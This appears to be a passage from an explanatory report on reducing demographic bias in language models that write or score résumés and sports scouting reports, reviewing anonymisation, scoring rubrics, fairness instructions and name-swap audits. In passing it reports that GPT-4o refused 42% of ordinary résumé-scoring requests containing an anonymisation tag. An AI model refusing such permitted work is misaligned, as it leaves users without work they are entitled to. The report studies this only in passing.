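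After editing, the gaps in the four open models typically fell below 1 point and were always below 2.5. The directions came from a separate set of artificial examples, which makes the result on real CVs more convincing. The method also reduced the gap when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college, such as Howard University, or a mainly white one, such as Georgetown.

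The intervention lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings where the models had been unbiased, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Cruder removal can do much more damage. Setting the value along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. When Mahesh used a related method to erase gender from Llama's activations, 95% of its sentences contained none of the agentic or communal words on his lists.

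Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by making race and gender less available to the model, while Sun and colleagues reduced it by making race more prominent. Both results could be right, because information about race may have helped the model avoid a stereotype in the word-pairing task but led it to favour Black candidates in the hiring task. If so, a developer who wants fairer scouting reports can't tell from either study which change would help.

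Karvonen and Marks measured interview decisions and didn't aim to remove every association with race or gender. Someone could test their method on profiles by swapping the names and counting the descriptors. The test should also check whether the model can still write accurately about a player's part in integrating a league and keep a coach's pronouns right, because a small drop on MMLU wouldn't reveal those errors. Even a perfect method wouldn't correct any bias in the scouts' own reports.

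## What reduces the bias when a finished model is used?

Most people who use a language model to write or read assessments can't retrain it or edit its weights, but they can change what they give it, what they ask for and how they check the result. Withholding information the model doesn't need has stronger evidence behind it than telling the model to be fair. But nearly all the evidence comes from scores and yes-or-no decisions, and very few studies count the descriptors in what a model writes.

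### Removing names and other cues

The simplest measure is to remove a person's name before the model reads the file. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score 60 Japanese-format résumés from 1 to 10 under male and female names. The résumés scored 0.16 points higher on average under female names. A filter that replaced the names with a tag removed almost the whole gap in the four models the researchers could assess. The fifth, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the requests that contained the tag. A plain label such as "Candidate 14" might avoid these refusals, but the researchers didn't try one.

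Removing the name guaranteed this result, because the two versions of each résumé were otherwise identical. Real files contain other cues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested 18 models on résumés for jobs in Singapore that contained no names and differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Models could identify ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages, and gender nearly as well, mainly from activities and hobbies. They also tended to rank Chinese and Caucasian men highest. Some of these cues could be relevant to a job, since a robotics club suggests technical interest. But when the résumés differed only in the stated language, which no job required, all four models tested this way still favored the version associated with Chinese candidates most often.

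### The German résumés

A model can also add cues of its own. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) took 30 anonymised questionnaires from a German job-matching company, each listing a person's skills, experience and preferences. They paired every questionnaire with 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3 then wrote a German résumé for each of the 1,200 combinations. Every applicant was 40, and the prompt told the models to fill any gaps with realistic details.

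The researchers then deleted the personal details and every mention of the name. They also neutralised gendered job titles, so that *Beraterin* (female consultant) became *Berater*, and *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman) became a single combined form. They trained a simple classifier to guess the gender and origin of the original name from the remaining words, and tested it on questionnaires it had not seen, where random guessing would be right half the time.

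| Model | Gender guessed correctly | Origin guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

The main clue to gender was *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist, which all three models used more for women. In GPT-4o-mini's résumés, the combined form of *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* (male and female specialist) was associated with men, probably because the model called men *Fachmann* but women *Fachkraft* instead of *Fachfrau*, so merging the two gendered words didn't hide gender. Gemini used *Profi* (professional) more for men, as Qwen did with the words for "sport" and "results-oriented".

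Cues to origin were much weaker. The highest accuracy was 56.6%, for the largest Qwen model. The classifier relied partly on the word *Muttersprache* (mother tongue), usually in the phrase "Turkish (mother tongue)". Such a phrase could reveal one applicant's origin even if it appears too rarely to improve average accuracy.

Leininger and colleagues also counted agentic and communal words and found no broad difference between the résumés for men and women. A text can therefore reveal someone's gender without crediting them with different qualities, since calling someone a *Fachkraft* or a *Fachmann* is much the same compliment. A screening system could still react to the gender clue, but the researchers didn't test this. Word counts are a crude measure, and each questionnaire contained about 95 selected answers, which probably left the models less room to invent qualities than a bare request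 for a reference would.

Removing the name before the model writes anything, as the researchers recommend, prevents the wording from depending on it. The wording can still depend on cues in the person's own documents, which are hard to remove completely. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, obscured names, pronouns and other signs of gender in 1,112 real applications to a master's programme. Given one of these applications from a random man and one from a random woman, a classifier would still rate the man's as more likely to come from a man about 81% of the time.

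Anonymisation fails for a famous athlete because a model can recognise him from his record and recall how journalists have described him. A quarterback's team, college, draft position and best season are enough to identify him. A club could round the statistics and leave out the team and the dates, but the report would lose much of its value. For a well-known player, it makes more sense to control which claims the model may make than to hide who he is.

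### Numbers and scoring guides

Inferences from a person's group affect a model's answer most when the file doesn't settle the question. Including a relevant number leaves the model less to guess. In the audit by Haim and colleagues, this reduced the differences in answers between names much more reliably than a written description did.

Context about the employer can make the bias worse, because it adds no information about the candidate. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, the more realistic prompts included an instruction to interview only the top 10% of candidates, which raises the standard but gives no guidance on how to judge who meets it.

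A fixed scoring guide turns one open question into many narrow ones. With admissions staff, Isley and colleagues drew up 396 criteria, covering matters such as coursework, grades and work experience. GPT-5 models scored each application on the criteria, and a separate statistical model learned to predict the admissions officers' overall scores from them. To test whether this would resist bias, the researchers deliberately distorted the officers' scores by adding an average of *b* points for men and subtracting *b* for women. In theory, a model trained on the distorted scores should have a bias of

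bias = bias without the distortion + 2b × change in P(male)

The last term is how much the estimated probability that an applicant is male changes when only the application's gender cues change. For a model that used the full text, it was 0.91, so with *b* at 1 the distortion would add 1.82 points in men's favour, on a scale from 4 to 20. For the model that used the criteria, the bias stayed close to zero however large the distortion was, because changing a name or pronoun hardly affects whether someone has taken statistics.

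The artificial distortion depended only on gender, which suits this method. If past assessors had instead undervalued something women do more often, such as public service, a model trained on their scores would learn to undervalue it too. A guide also cannot correct for a biased letter if one of its criteria is the strength of the letter.

The design of the scoring guide also affects the results. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that short keyword prompts generally worked better than long scoring guides when models marked several traits of an essay. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), models tended to prefer score options in certain positions on the list, and the order of the criteria also changed the scores. A user can reduce the bias toward certain positions by repeating the assessment with the score options in a few different orders and averaging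 the results.

### Asking for evidence

The same idea can apply to written reports. Suppose a quarterback's file contains his sprint time and a note that he changed the play before a blitz (a rush by extra defenders) and threw a touchdown. The reports below are invented.

| | Loose request | Request for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Write a short report on this player. | Cover judgement, effort, speed and strength. Cite a play or statistic from the file for every descriptor, or write "no evidence". |
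| Possible report | An explosive athlete with natural gifts who can hurt defences with his legs. | Judgement: alert to pressure; changed the play before a blitz in week 6 and threw a touchdown. Effort: no evidence. Speed: fast; ran 40 yards in 4.5 seconds. Strength: no evidence. |

The loose request lets the model ignore the changed play. The second request makes it look for evidence of judgement in every player's file. The fixed headings are essential, because a model required only to cite evidence could cite one man's sprint time and another man's reading of the blitz. The phrase "natural gifts" also drops out, because a sprint time shows that a player is fast but not that he was born fast.

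The model could still choose a weaker example for one player than for another, or cite a play that never happened, so someone has to check the citations. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) notes that checklists make automated scoring less dependent on a single overall judgement. But no published test appears to show that requiring evidence reduces framing bias.

Asking a model to explain its verdict is a weaker requirement, because almost any plausible reason satisfies it. Tan and colleagues asked models for two or three sentences of explanation before each verdict. In head-to-head comparisons, the average gap in win rates between the best- and worst-treated groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points, although some models improved.

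### Instructions to be fair

Instructions are easy to add, and some reduce bias. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, tested several on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, using yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. The best one stated rules of equal treatment, gave the model the role of an unbiased expert and told it to identify the relevant facts before deciding. It reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27%.

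Assigning a model a role seems to do little by itself to reduce the bias. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated salaries for matched male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates in both roles. The expert role narrowed the gap in three models and widened it in two.

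Telling a model which bias to avoid has not clearly worked better. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models to disregard the candidate's name and gender, and not to infer gender from the name. The advantage for women fell from 0.16 points to 0.14, a change that chance could explain. But the true reduction could still be about two fifths, so this result doesn't contradict the 27% reduction that Huijzer and Chen found. Neither study tested the equivalent instruction for a scouting report, which would tell the model to avoid praising one group for mental qualities and another for physical ones.

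The closest test of a second draft with the name changed is *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), by Christian and Mazor. They gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people of different races and genders, along with blind versions that never mentioned race or gender. The table shows the average distance, in log-odds, between the models' answers and their answers to the blind versions. A distance of 1.34 would move a 50% chance of "yes" to 79% or 21%.

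| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, even though the first three partly reduced the differences between groups. With the redacted version, the remaining differences were no longer statistically significant. But the instructions also changed the answers for everyone, often towards "yes", and some reversed a bias. In one scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men by default and women when told to answer as if it didn't know.

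The method that worked was to put the redacted case to a fresh copy of the model, then give that copy's answer to the original model, which usually accepted it. The models rarely did this well on their own initiative, so the researchers supplied the fresh copy's answers themselves.

An editor can check a written report for bias by having the model draft it again from the same file under a different name, preferably in a new conversation. If the model can still see its first draft, it may copy it under the new name, and the two drafts could match even if the first was biased. If a descriptor appears under only one name, the editor can check it against the file. A difference between one pair of drafts can justify a closer look, but it can't establish that the name was the cause.

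In the hiring game with invented villages, a bonus for a specific outcome worked far better than a general appeal to fairness, which suggests another reason not to rely on such appeals.

### When the source reports are biased

Removing a player's name doesn't change what scouts wrote about him. Keita and colleagues tested the effect of such wording by combining male and female names with different descriptors on 300 résumés. One set of descriptors included "decisive" and "technical lead", and the other included "empathetic" and "people manager". With the name held constant, the first set raised salary estimates by 1.0% to 2.9% in all four models and both roles. Some of these phrases describe different kinds of work, so the increase isn't necessarily unfair. But it came from the wording, which anonymisation would leave in place. The models' short recommendations also repeated some of the inserted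 words.

A faithful summary will therefore pass on the scouts' framing. A coach may still want one to learn what the scouts thought, and can check it against their reports. Huijzer and Chen tested an instruction to use only sentences or phrases from the original, which makes checking easier. They found little sign that the models' summaries treated demographic groups differently. However, they measured tone, similarity to the source and later yes-or-no decisions. These measures would not reliably detect a summary that kept comments about one man's intelligence and another man's speed.

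One argument for rewriting a slanted description is that repeating it gives it a wider audience. But if scouts discussed only a player's speed, a model that adds praise for his judgement to balance the report is inventing that praise. Even ordinary summaries can change the emphasis. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the older models tested changed the tone of interviews and product reviews, for example from neutral to positive, in about 15% of summaries, and one did so in 34.5%. Pastorino and Moosavi compared 27 models in *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) and found that the models' news summaries often contained more framing than summaries written by people.

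A third option is to attribute each description to its author: "The regional scout, who watched two games, called him a freak athlete. None of the scouts assessed how he reads defences." This separates opinion from fact and shows what the reports leave out, so the club can send someone to watch for it. Attribution may not stop "freak athlete" from influencing a reader, and no published study appears to have tested whether it does. Still, it is probably the best default when the original reports matter, because it preserves the scouts' wording without endorsing it or inventing a correction.

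### Auditing with real documents

An organisation can check whether these measures work by running a name-swap test on its own documents, with the prompt and model it uses. Knowledge at Wharton describes an audit of 11 models in which Prasanna Tambe and colleagues changed only the names and pronouns in real application materials. Women and racial minorities received slightly higher ratings than white men, so an audit should look for bias in both directions. The article also advises matching the audit to the use, because a model that treats groups alike in hiring may not do so in another task.

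The swap has to be thorough. Isley and colleagues also changed titles, family terms such as "son", gendered job titles and single-sex organisations such as fraternities. The auditor should also run some files twice unchanged, because Hoffstedde and colleagues found that about 17% of pairs of identical requests received different scores, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

Suppose a club runs 100 scouting files under both a white-associated and a Black-associated name, using a different pair of names for each file. In 14 files, the model mentions judgement only under the white-associated name, and in 6 only under the Black-associated name. The gap is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of

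SE = √(14 + 6 − (14 − 6)² / 100) / 100 ≈ 0.044

The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the club can't yet rule out chance. If the rates were the same in 300 files, the interval would run from 3 to 13 points.

The club should also count the descriptors in the scouts' original reports, which a name swap doesn't test. If it adopts scoring headings or a new instruction, it can repeat the name swap on the same files to see whether the gap shrinks. It should also repeat the name swap whenever the supplier updates the model.
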